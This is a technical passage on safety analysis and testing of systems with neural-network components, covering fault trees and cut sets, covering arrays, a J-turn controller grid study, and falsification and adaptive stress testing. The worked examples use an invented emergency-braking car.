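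If each reported cut set is already minimal, the loop needs at most one question for each minimal cut set and one for each minimal set of working parts that keeps the system safe. For the invented car this is five questions, three for the cut sets and two for the sets that keep it safe. One safe set is the brakes, the power supply and the camera network, and the other is the brakes, the power supply and the radar. Checking every combination of the four failures would take 16 questions. With 80 possible failures it would take more than 10²⁴, but the loop may still need only a few dozen if the system has few minimal sets of both kinds. Each question may be very hard for the solver, however.

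When the list is too long, analysts often stop at small sets, because many failures rarely occur together. Searching in order of increasing size suits this approach. Bozzano explains that such a search can be interrupted at any time and still give a lower and an upper bound on the full collection of minimal cut sets. For example, an analyst who has finished the pairs knows that every missing set has at least three members.

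Large sets are improbable only if their members are close to independent. If six cameras each failed independently in one encounter out of a hundred, all six would fail in one encounter out of a trillion. A film of road salt over all six would make a joint failure far more common. An analyst who stops at sets of three would miss this joint failure unless the model included the salt as a separate event.

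### When another failure prevents the accident

The fourth step of the search excludes every set that contains a known cut set. This loses nothing if adding failures never prevents the accident, because every excluded set then causes it too. Engineers call this property monotonicity, or coherence. Every fault tree made only of AND and OR gates has it. Some standard algorithms depend on it, including one in *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), which compares methods for analysing fault trees.

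Safety mechanisms can break monotonicity. Suppose engineers add a safe stop to the invented car, so that the controller gently stops the car if the camera signal disappears. Glare does not trigger the safe stop, because images still arrive even though the network finds no pedestrian in them. If glare hides the pedestrian (G) and the radar also misses the pedestrian (R), the car hits the pedestrian. But if the camera has also failed completely (L), this third failure prevents the collision because the car has already stopped.

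The safe stop also changes the effect of a power failure, which cuts off the camera signal. If the controller has its own power, the car now stops, so {P} is no longer a cut set and a total loss of the signal is less dangerous than a partial fault.

By the definition above, {G, R} is still a minimal cut set, but it no longer guarantees a collision. Prime implicants describe such systems exactly. An implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees the top event whatever happens to the other parts. Each condition requires either that a certain failure has occurred or that it has not. An implicant is prime if removing any one of its conditions would remove the guarantee. If the brakes work, the prime implicant for the car with a safe stop is {G, R, not L}. In a monotone system, the prime implicants are the same as the minimal cut sets.

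Prime implicants sometimes include combinations that look odd to an engineer. Jahanian discusses a gas pipe with an isolation valve that should close after a leak and a relief valve that should then release the pressure. An explosion can happen in two obvious ways. The isolation valve may fail to close, so that gas reaches an ignition source that may or may not be active, or it may close but the relief valve fails, so that the pipe bursts next to a permanent flame.

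A third prime implicant consists of the leak, the failed relief valve and the active ignition source. It omits the isolation valve because this combination causes an explosion whether or not that valve closes. Jahanian considers this a mathematical consequence rather than a practical scenario, because the state of the isolation valve becomes clear before the relief valve matters. A designer may still find it useful, because it shows that a better isolation valve would not help in this case.

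Some programs avoid the complication by leaving out every "not". This is reasonable if the absent failure is rare, because its absence is almost certain. When Jahanian gives each failure of the gas pipe a probability of 0.05, the simplification raises the estimated chance of an explosion by only about 5 percent, from 0.0025 to 0.0026. The error is larger for conditions in the surroundings. If a network fails only when the headlights are off, and they are off on half of all drives, leaving out "headlights off" doubles the estimated failure rate. It also hides the simple remedy of switching on the headlights.

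Ruijters and Stoelinga mention that a failure which repairs the system often points to a modelling error. This warning makes sense for pumps and valves, but much less for a controller that is supposed to change its behaviour when it detects a fault. Conditions that affect a learned component may also cancel each other. For instance, thin cloud lowers the contrast of an image but may also soften a low sun that would otherwise blind the camera. Engineers should check such combinations before they exclude all the larger sets.

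### Whether a neural network fits into a fault tree

Engineers have traditionally used fault trees for systems in which they know what each part is supposed to do. Aviation standards require fault trees as part of a safety assessment, along with a complete specification for each item. Clavière and colleagues reject this approach for neural networks because the networks lack such a specification. Their case study is a version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which networks choose between five manoeuvres, such as a weak left turn or no turn.

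The objection is stronger for some networks than for others. A basic event needs only a way to tell whether it has occurred, not a full specification. For the braking car's network, "did not report the pedestrian in time" meets this requirement because the pedestrian's position is a physical fact. "Chose the wrong turn" is far harder to judge. A weak left turn may be harmless or fatal depending on how the other aircraft moves and what the networks choose next, so an engineer can judge it only by following the whole encounter. Fault trees are therefore better suited to learned components that supply estimates than to those that choose commands.

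Pai draws a fault tree of this kind for the emergency braking system of a taxiing aircraft. One basic event stands for insufficient performance of the learned sign detector and has its own share of the permitted failure probability. But a single event does not show when the detector performs badly.

Marc Zeller tried to include this information in *Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT)* (2022), which builds on component fault trees. In this method, every component has its own small tree, which shows how failures at the component's inputs and faults inside it lead to failures at its outputs (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021, *PANORover*). Engineers connect the small trees in the same way as the components, which produces a fault tree for the whole system.

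Zeller's extension adds deficiencies to the faults. A deficiency is a functional insufficiency together with the triggering condition that exposes it. In the invented car, the small tree for the camera could contain a broken lens as a fault and "the network cannot cope with a low sun, and the sun is low" as a deficiency. A minimal cut set can then combine this deficiency with an electrical fault in the radar. Analysing faults and deficiencies separately could easily miss this combination.

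The case study is the PANORover, a toy vehicle that a person drives by remote control. It brakes by itself when it detects an obstacle, overriding the driver if necessary. A neural network detects pedestrians in the camera image, and software combines its results with those of distance sensors. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* traces two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, through every component from the motors back to the sensors. The minimal cut sets showed where the design lacked protection. Because the method is modular, different experts could work on different components.

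This shows that the method is workable, but it is weak evidence that the method finds dangerous combinations that other methods miss, because its own developer applied it to a toy vehicle. Zeller also lists several open problems. The most serious is that nobody yet has a way to assign probabilities to deficiencies. A deficiency's probability would depend on how often the triggering condition occurs and how often the network then fails. Zeller suggests Bayesian networks as a possible solution.

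He adds that engineers should sometimes model the insufficiency and the triggering condition as separate events. One reason is that several components may share a trigger. If two cameras each have a low-sun deficiency, a tree with two unrelated basic events treats their failures as independent, although low sun can affect both at once. A separate low-sun event connected to both cameras shows the common cause.

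Siemens later worked on a more realistic system, a learned obstacle detector for a driverless regional train, in a 16-partner project that ran from 2022 to 2024. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) organise the safety argument around a list of concerns about AI. They consider existing methods good enough for many of these, such as inaccurate data labels and overfitting. But the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with unreliability in corner cases, the unusual situations that a train may meet in normal service. To test the detector on such cases, the engineers would first have needed a method for identifying them.

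## Interactions between conditions

Fault trees and solvers require a model of how failures spread through a system. Nobody has such a model for a trained network operating in rain, glare and dirt, so engineers have to run the system under combinations of these conditions and see what happens. Two conditions interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the invented car, fog that cuts the camera's detection distance to 20 metres does no harm while the radar works, because the radar still detects the pedestrian at 35 metres. If the radar is degraded, the same fog leaves the car 15 metres less in which to stop.

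### Covering arrays

A t-way combination is a choice of values for t of the conditions, with the other conditions left free. "Fog and a degraded radar" is a two-way combination, whatever the road is like. A covering array of strength t is a table of tests in which every t-way combination appears at least once. Each row is a test and each column a condition. Four tests, for example, cover every pair of values for three of the invented car's conditions:

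| Test | Fog (20 metres) | Degraded radar | Wet road | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | Stops 21 metres short |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | Stops 10.5 metres short |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | Stops 10.5 metres short |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | Stops 6 metres short |

The car passes all four tests but hits the pedestrian at 6 m/s when all three conditions are present. An array of strength t is certain to expose a failure only if some combination of t or fewer of the listed values always causes it.

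With only three yes-or-no conditions, covering every three-way combination takes all eight possible tests, so the array saves nothing. It does reduce the number of tests when there are more conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations. Three of the ten can be chosen in 120 ways, each with eight settings, which makes 120 × 8 = 960 three-way combinations. Every test covers 120 of these, one for each choice of three conditions. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an array that covers all 960 in 13 tests. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) gives the same figures. Thirteen random tests would miss about 170 of the 960, because each combination has a 7/8 chance of being absent from any one test.

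The number of tests is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n, for n conditions with v values each, so it grows much faster with t than with n. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in an earlier article also called *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, needed 444 tests to cover the triples of 20 conditions with five values each, and 3,019 to cover the sets of four. With 30 conditions, covering the sets of four took only 3,749 tests. NIST advises testers to keep the number of values per condition below about ten, but it has produced arrays for more than 2,000 conditions.

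A condition that causes a failure by itself can make many of an array's tests uninformative. A failed power supply, for example, always makes the invented car hit the pedestrian. If "power failure" is one of the columns, about half of the tests will include it, and those tests can't show how fog or wet roads affect the car. Testers should examine such a condition separately and leave it out of the array.

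### How many conditions a software failure needs

Covering arrays would be of little use if most failures needed eight or nine conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes a series of studies from 1999 to 2004 that counted how many conditions it took to trigger known software failures. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei collect results from several kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions:

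| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

One or two conditions cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. NIST has never seen a failure that needed more than six conditions, and describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", with the qualifier "within reason". These counts include only failures that somebody had noticed and traced. A failure that needed eight conditions would be rare in use and hard to diagnose, so the counts probably understate how many such failures exist.

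Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because few branches in conventional programs test many variables. A branch is a decision such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", and a fault in the code behind it causes a failure only when the program takes that branch. The number of variables in the branch expression therefore limits how many conditions must combine to cause the failure. Of 7,685 branch expressions in the software of five airborne systems, 74 percent involved a single variable and 98 percent involved three or fewer.

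This explanation does not apply to neural networks, which combine many inputs in weighted sums instead of testing a few at a time. Suppose, as a simplification, that the camera network gives a clearly visible pedestrian a score of 0.9 and reports a pedestrian when the score is above 0.5. Each of ten adverse conditions lowers the score by 0.07. Any five of them together lower it to 0.55, so the network still reports the pedestrian, but any six lower it to 0.48 and cause a miss.

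Only one of the 13 tests in NIST's array for ten conditions would expose this failure. That test has all ten conditions present. Of the others, one has none and 11 have four or five each. Testers may be unable to stage the test with all ten, because some conditions, such as a low sun and darkness, cannot occur together.

The rule might still hold for some networks, but NIST's counts can't settle this because they come from ordinary software. Combinations can also help identify inputs unlike anything in a network's training data. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and its position on another network's map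 of similar images. They called an image uncovered if any two of its feature values had never occurred together in training.

At a rotation of 30 degrees, the network read 76 percent of the covered images correctly and 51 percent of the uncovered ones. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49 and 18 percent. When Cody and colleagues left map position out of the features, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation hardly affects the other three features. Other methods measure structural coverage, which is how much of a network's internal activity the tests exercise. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and listed the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

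### Tracing a failed test to the conditions responsible

Any of the combinations of conditions in a failed test could have caused the failure, and a test with 20 conditions contains 4,845 four-way combinations. To narrow them down, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe listing the combinations in the failed tests and crossing out every one that also appears in a passed test. If the same test always gives the same result, a combination that is enough to cause the failure cannot appear in a passed test, so it will stay on the list.

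Usually several suspects remain. In one of the guide's examples, a faulty line in a program runs only if conditions c and d are on and at least one of a and b is off. Elimination leaves two suspects, "a off, c on, d on" and "b off, c on, d on". Both are correct, but neither gives the programmer the simple explanation that the fault is in the code that handles c and d. *BayesFLo* (2024) ranks the suspects by the probability that each is the root cause, given all the passed and failed tests.

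Testers can also shrink the failed combination by running more tests, much as a solver shrinks a cut set. They return one condition at a time to normal and leave it there only if the test still fails. With ten conditions, this takes ten extra runs.

Elimination, *BayesFLo* and this last method all assume that the same test always gives the same result. A frozen network gives the same answer to the same image, but many different images fit the description "fog, degraded radar, wet road", and the car may stop safely in some and not in others. Cody and colleagues therefore warn that testing each combination once may not be enough.

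Suppose that a combination of conditions raises the collision rate from 1 percent to 10 percent. The car will still pass a single test of that combination nine times out of ten, and elimination will then wrongly rule it out as a cause. With 44 runs, testers have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one collision. But a harmless combination, with the usual 1 percent rate, also has a 36 percent chance of producing a collision in 44 runs. Testers therefore have to compare collision rates, because a single collision doesn't show that a combination raises the risk.

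Comparing collision rates takes many more runs than testing each condition once. If returning one condition to normal lowers the rate from 10 to 5 percent, testers need about 430 runs with the condition and 430 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Checking ten conditions against the same 430 original runs takes about 4,700 runs in total, instead of ten. If the simulator can replay a failed run exactly, with the same random numbers, testers can go back to one run per condition, but the results then apply to that particular failure, which may not be typical of the others.

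### Predicting combinations from single conditions and pairs

Engineers could skip testing most larger combinations if they could predict the effect of three or four conditions together from tests of single conditions and pairs. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) presents a tool that makes such predictions for classification and detection networks. A tester chooses several ways to alter the inputs, such as blur, brightness and zoom, and a setting gives each alteration a severity from 0 to 5. The robustness score for a setting is the share of test inputs that the network gets right. Three alterations with six levels each give 6³ = 216 settings. One leaves the inputs unchanged, 15 use a single alteration, 75 use two and 125 use all three.

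If the alterations act independently, the score for a combination can be predicted by multiplying the scores for each alteration alone. In an example from Arif and colleagues, three alterations score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 when applied alone. The first two together should then score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and all three 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The tool can use a standard statistical test to compare such predictions with the measured scores for pairs. If they agree, it can also estimate the scores for triples by multiplication.

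The calculation treats the network as perfect on unaltered inputs, but one network in the experiments, an object detector for driving scenes, is right on those inputs only 82.2 percent of the time. Three alterations that had no effect would each score 0.822, and the product of those scores would be 0.56. Dividing each score by the starting accuracy before multiplying would correct this.

Independence is also a strong assumption, for the same reason as with sensor faults. Suppose that any image the network gets wrong under one alteration stays wrong when others are added. The combined score is then 0.7, rather than 0.504, if the errors under the three alterations overlap as much as possible, and 0.4 if they don't overlap at all. It can be lower still if the combination also causes errors on images that the network gets right under each alteration alone.

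For alterations that are not independent, TestifAI trains a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, on the results for single alterations and pairs. Arif and colleagues checked its predictions on five tasks: handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. They report an aggregate error of less than 7 percent for combinations of three and four alterations. Where all three alterations had a severity of 3 or more, a region with no training results, the largest error was 0.109.

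Skipping the tests that combine three conditions cuts the number of network runs by 58 percent. TestifAI also stops each test once its score has settled, which raises the reduction to 62 to 83 percent on four of the five tasks. Arif and colleagues summarise the reduction as 60 to 80 percent. For the same number of tests, training on single conditions and pairs also gave better predictions than training on settings drawn at random from the whole range.

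These savings are useful for estimating average accuracy, but less reassuring for a rare and dangerous combination, because the method works only if the effects of larger combinations are already visible in the pairs. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running some of the triples when testers suspect a stronger interaction. A random forest also averages results from its training data, so it cannot predict a score below the worst of them and may overestimate scores for severe triples.

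The invented car stops safely in all seven combinations of fog, a degraded radar and a wet road that include at most two of the three conditions. These seven passes give a model no basis for predicting a collision when all three occur together. Testers can predict it if they record the final gap in metres instead of a pass. The gap is 21 metres in good conditions. A wet road reduces it by 10.5 metres, and fog with a degraded radar reduces it by 15. Subtracting both reductions from 21 gives −4.5 metres, so the car needs 4.5 metres more than it has to stop safely.

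### A stunt manoeuvre on a full grid

None of the TestifAI tasks involves a closed loop. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned controller in simulation under every combination of six conditions. The controller, G-Maneuver, performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. It chooses a schedule of five phases and the points at which the car switches between them. Its developers had evaluated the approach on dry asphalt from a single starting state and reported a success rate of 90.11 percent.

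Chandra Shekar and colleagues chose most of the conditions by reasoning back from physical hazards, as in STPA. They accepted a trial if the car turned between 170 and 190 degrees while the controller was active and had almost stopped rotating and sliding when the controller handed back control. The grid had 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 points, and each was run once:

| Condition | Values | Trials accepted |
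|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, rain, fog | 20.1, 20.1, 22.6 and 4.9 percent |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 seconds | None at 0.5 seconds, otherwise 17.0 to 27.1 percent |
| Reverse speed at which steering starts | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | Depends on the heading threshold |
| Heading threshold, the turn at which counter-steering starts | 75, 90, 105 degrees | Depends on the reverse speed |
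| Time of day | Day, night | 16.8 and 17.0 percent |
| Driving time after the manoeuvre | 0, 5, 10 seconds | 16.7 to 17.2 percent |

The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7 percent), and in 195 of these (16.9 percent of all trials) it also settled as required. It turned too little in 666 trials and too far in 271.

The fall from 90.11 to 16.9 percent shows that the controller's success depends on its training conditions, but it overstates how badly the original controller performs in new surroundings. The reverse speed and the heading threshold are part of the controller's own schedule, and the researchers varied them deliberately to see how precise the switching had to be. Six of the 12 pairs of thresholds had no accepted trials. With the best pair, the car passed 54 of 96 trials. All 54 were among the 72 trials with a wait of at least 2.5 seconds, so the success rate at those waits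 was 75 percent.

The reverse-speed and heading thresholds interact strongly. At a reverse speed of 10 m/s, switching to counter-steering later raised the pass rate, which ranged from 37.5 to 56.2 percent. At 6 m/s, 43.8 percent of trials passed with the earliest switch, at 75 degrees, and none passed with either later switch. An engineer who varied the heading threshold only at 10 m/s would recommend a later switch, which would make every trial fail at 6 m/s.

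Fog appears to be by far the worst weather, although the simulated road was less slippery in fog than in rain. Every fog trial also began with the car already rolling at 0.49 m/s, so the results cannot show whether the fog or the initial speed caused the failures. A full grid separates the effects of only those conditions that the testers vary independently. Running some fog trials from a standstill and some clear-weather trials with the rolling start would separate the two effects.

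The researchers think the short wait, half a second, left the car still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road. They also tested a real car in two low-speed J-turns. It turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, as the simulation had predicted, but the simulator gave peak sideways accelerations of up to about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt, and only about a tenth of the real car's roll. They suspect that the simulated suspension caused these errors. The strongest effect in the grid may therefore come from the least reliable part of the simulator.

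### Searching the grid with fewer trials

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also used the full grid to check the results of a search that needs fewer trials. The search starts with the extreme values of each condition, in every kind of weather. Wherever one trial passes and another on the same line fails, it tests the point halfway between them, and repeats this until it locates the boundary. It then tests points in the middle of the grid, and finally all the neighbours of every accepted point.

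The search stopped after 631 trials, 54.8 percent of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted points. The 14 it missed lie in two small, isolated safe regions, at reverse speeds of 14 and 18 m/s with a heading threshold of 75 degrees. The search had tried 36 points at the first pair of settings and 32 at the second, and all of them failed. A common coverage measure, the share of each condition's values that appear in at least one test, was still 100 percent.

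A random sample of 631 points would have found only about 107 of the accepted points. But it would almost certainly have hit the larger island, which contains 12 of them, because the chance of missing all 12 is below one in 10,000. Random sampling is better than the adaptive search at finding separate regions, though the adaptive search is better at tracing a region once it has found part of it. Missing a safe island does little harm, but in a system that usually works, the islands would be regions of failure, and missing one could be fatal. It therefore makes sense to reserve some trials for random points.

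The island at 18 m/s may not be safe, since it consists of only two accepted trials out of 96. Time of day and driving time afterwards had no visible effect on the manoeuvre, so the 96 trials can be treated as 16 settings with six runs each. At most two of the six runs can have passed at any setting in the island. A grid with one trial per point can't reveal such unreliable settings unless, as here, some of its conditions turn out not to matter.

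### How the pass criterion changes the result

The simulation software that Chandra Shekar and colleagues used had its own test for a successful J-turn. It measured the change of heading over the whole run, including the time after the controller had handed back control. It allowed an error of 25 degrees, compared with 10 in the researchers' test, and failed any run in which the simulator reported a collision. The software counted 156 trials as successes and the researchers counted 195, but only 80 trials passed both tests.

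Of the 76 trials that passed only the built-in score, 64 never completed the turn during the manoeuvre and 12 completed it without settling. The built-in score also rejected 115 trials that the researchers accepted. In 73 of these, the only reason was a collision reported when the simulator reset the scene, and in the other 42 the car's heading had drifted after the manoeuvre.

The best schedule also differed between the two tests. The highest success rate on the built-in score was 54.2 percent, for a reverse speed of 18 m/s and a heading threshold of 105 degrees. None of the 96 trials with these thresholds passed the researchers' test. The car typically turned 158 degrees under control, within 25 degrees of the target, and reached 180 only by coasting afterwards.

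The criterion also affects how many conditions a failure seems to need. If the invented car has to stop at least 8 metres short of the pedestrian, it fails with just fog and a degraded radar on a dry road, where it stops 6 metres short. The four-test array at the start of this section would then reveal the weakness, although it contains no test with all three conditions. A stricter criterion can therefore help testers find a dangerous combination of three conditions by testing only pairs. It also rejects some safe runs, so testers should record the distance and not just whether the car passed.

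### Choosing between one-at-a-time, t-way and full-grid testing

For ten yes-or-no conditions, testing one at a time takes 11 tests, one with everything normal and one for each condition. The array that covers every triple takes 13. One-at-a-time testing needs only two fewer tests, but its results are easier to interpret because any change has a single possible cause among the listed conditions. It is a reasonable way to find conditions that are dangerous by themselves before building an array, and to measure separate effects that known physics allows testers to add up, such as the distances lost to fog and to a wet road. It is a poor way to show that a condition is harmless, since in the invented car a degraded radar makes no difference unless the camera is also impaired.

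Covering arrays are useful for finding out whether any small combination of conditions causes a failure when there are many conditions with a few values each. The tests need to give repeatable results or be quick enough to run many times. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) used covering arrays to choose discrete conditions for a simulated car with neural-network perception, and combined them with falsification.

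For a learned controller, the design of the whole system is a better guide to t than NIST's counts. The invented car has two sensors, so a collision may require one condition that defeats the camera, another that defeats the radar and a third that uses up the remaining distance. Therefore t should be at least three, and it has to be five if each sensor fails only under a pair of conditions. NIST's free array generator can apply a higher strength to some conditions than to others, so testers can cover larger combinations of the conditions that affect the sensors and brakes, and only pairs of the rest.

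A full grid is worth running when there are few conditions, simulation takes little compute, and engineers need to know both whether the system can fail and where it works. The reversal in the J-turn is a good example. A covering array for pairs would include each pair of thresholds at least once, but a single trial could not distinguish a success rate of 56 percent from one of 12.5 percent. Testers can shrink the grid by first dropping conditions that have no effect anywhere in a preliminary sample. Without time of day and driving time after the manoeuvre, the J-turn grid would have had 192 points, and the same 1,152 trials would have allowed six deliberate repetitions of each. Even then, the grid would contain no trials at 12 m/s, between a speed at which the manoeuvre often worked and one at which it almost never did. Only methods that analyse whole regions of input at once can rule out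 failures between the grid points.

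## Searching for failures that unfold over time

Grids and covering arrays work when conditions stay fixed during a run. If conditions can change from moment to moment, the number of combinations becomes enormous. The invented car takes 25 cycles to reach the pedestrian if it never brakes, and in each cycle the camera network and the radar can each detect or miss the pedestrian. This gives 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, and a simulator running a thousand per second would need about 36,000 years to try them all. Engineers instead score each run by how close it came to a failure and use the scores to choose the next sequence.

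### Measuring how close a run came to failure

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its simplest formulas compare one quantity with a threshold, as in "the gap is above zero". Longer formulas combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and with time operators such as "always" and "eventually", which can have a time limit. For example, a formula from Corso and colleagues requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. The safety property of the invented car is "always (gap > 0)".

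The robustness score of a run says by how much the run satisfies or violates such a formula. It follows from a few rules:

- A comparison scores the margin by which the quantity clears its threshold, which is negative if it falls short.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.
- "Always" takes the lowest score at any moment in the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

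Suppose the road is wet and both sensors miss the pedestrian in the first five cycles. The car travels 7 metres before it starts braking at 4 m/s²:

| Time (seconds) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 35 |
| 0.5 (braking starts) | 14 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4.0 (car stops) | 0 | 3.5 |

The smallest gap is 3.5 metres, so the robustness score is 3.5. Each further cycle in which both sensors miss lowers it by 1.4. With seven such cycles in total the score is 0.7, and with eight it is −0.7, a violation. The score can be negative only if the simulator lets the car continue past the pedestrian's position. If the simulation stops at impact, every collision scores zero, whether it is a bump or a crash at full speed.

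Scores that combine different quantities can mislead. In another of the survey's examples, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The score at each moment is the larger of the two margins. If the aircraft are at the same height and 2,000 feet apart, the score is 1,500, and it would still be 1,500 if one climbed 1,000 feet. Corso and colleagues note that quantities with large values can dominate the score in this way. Rescaling the quantities helps, but engineers may not know their ranges in advance.

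### Falsification as minimisation

Falsification usually searches for the disturbance sequence x with the lowest robustness score and stops once the score falls below zero. Many general-purpose search methods can do this. Simulated annealing, for example, makes a random change to the current sequence and keeps the change if the score falls. It sometimes keeps a change that raises the score, which helps it escape from a sequence that no small change can improve. Other methods grow a tree of partial runs from the starting state towards unexplored states.

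On a wet road, the invented car hits the pedestrian only if both sensors miss in each of the first eight cycles, so all 16 readings must be misses. If a tester chose every reading by tossing a coin, one sequence in 65,536 would cause a collision. A search guided by the score can find the misses one cycle at a time, because each cycle in which both sensors miss brings the car 1.4 metres closer to the pedestrian.

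Even so, a search that starts from a run without misses, changes one reading at a time and accepts only improvements will never find the collision. The score in that run is 10.5, and changing any one of the 50 readings leaves it at 10.5 because the other sensor still detects the pedestrian. The score falls only when the camera and the radar both miss in the first cycle. Simulated annealing can find the collision because it also accepts changes that leave the score the same. Real camera images make the search space far larger, so compositional falsification analyses the network and the rest of the loop separately.

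### Looking for the most likely failure

The run with the lowest score may be very unlikely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many fields there is almost always some sequence of events that leads to a failure. For instance, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any controller to avoid it. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore looks for the most likely failing sequence.

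*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the method as a loop in which a solver chooses a disturbance, and the simulator applies it and lets the controller respond. The simulator then returns the disturbance's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. The solver learns from this by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, log p(xₜ | sₜ), where sₜ is the current state. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the penalty is large enough, the most likely failing sequence has the highest total reward.

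The solver can be used without knowing how the controller works. Lee and colleagues also developed a version for simulators whose internal state is inaccessible, in which the solver chooses only the seeds of the random number generator. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. A variant runs a new system and an old one side by side and searches for sequences in which only the new one fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than the tree search used for aircraft and found more likely failures.

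The two objectives lead to different collisions. Suppose the road is wet and each sensor independently misses the pedestrian in one cycle out of ten. In the run with the lowest score, neither sensor ever detects the pedestrian, and the car hits them at 14 m/s. AST would return a run in which both sensors miss together in exactly eight cycles, because each additional joint miss makes the sequence a hundred times less likely. In that run, the car has slowed to about 2.4 m/s at impact.

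If the simulation also included a failure of the shared power supply, with a probability of one in a million, AST would switch to that failure, because eight joint misses have a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶. This would be a mistake if the fault tree's figures are right, because a joint miss is then ten times as likely as a power failure. The fault tree treats a long series of misses as a single event, whereas this simulation draws every cycle independently. Lee and colleagues also assume independence over time, but they let the probabilities depend on the simulated state. Engineers can therefore make low sun part of the state, and the camera can then miss in many successive cycles without making the sequence much less likely.

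### Why the same failure keeps coming back

When the simulation includes the power supply, both searches are likely to settle on power failures. A power failure stops the car from braking at all, which gives the lowest score, and it is also the most probable failure in the model. Once a solver has learned to produce it, any other choice reduces the reward. Further runs mostly produce small variations on the same collision, a problem researchers call mode collapse.

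Engineers could remove the power failure from the simulation and search again, much as a solver excludes a minimal cut set it has already found. Excluding a failure is harder when the disturbances are continuous. If a camera's distance estimate is wrong by 2.1 metres in one failing run and by 2.2 metres in the next, it is unclear how wide a range of errors to exclude. The search will find the same failure again if the range is too narrow, and it may miss a different failure if the range is too wide.

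Another approach is to look for a representative sample of failures. The failure distribution is the distribution of disturbance sequences given that a failure occurs. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, write it as

p*(x) ∝ 1[ρ(f(x)) ≤ r] p(x)

Here f(x) is the run that x produces, ρ is its robustness score and r is the score at which a run counts as a failure. The bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The formula removes all safe sequences and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. By the fault tree's figures for the invented car, about 83 percent of collisions come from joint misses, 8 percent from the power supply and 8 percent from the brakes. A good sample would contain all three kinds of collision in roughly these proportions.

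Random simulation produces such a sample if engineers discard the safe runs, but the invented car would need about 83,000 encounters per collision. Delecki and colleagues used this method to collect about 1,000 failures of a simulated lunar lander to compare with faster methods. Collecting them took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

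Their faster method, DiFS, uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by practising on examples that have had noise added to them. In DiFS, the examples are disturbance sequences, and the model learns to generate a sequence for any robustness score that the user requests. The method has six steps:

1. Draw disturbance sequences from p(x), simulate them, record their scores and train the model on them.
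2. Choose a threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, such as the worst 30 percent, score below it.
3. Ask the model for new sequences, with requested scores spread evenly between the threshold and the failure level.
4. Simulate these sequences to get their true scores, which may differ from the requested ones, and add them to the data.
5. Lower the threshold to match the new runs, and retrain the model on the low-scoring runs collected so far.
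6. Repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

The model thus learns from near misses before it has seen many failures. The disturbance model p(x) enters only in the first step, and no later step ensures that the different kinds of failure appear in the right proportions. The output is therefore an approximation, and Delecki and colleagues compare it with true failures from random simulation.

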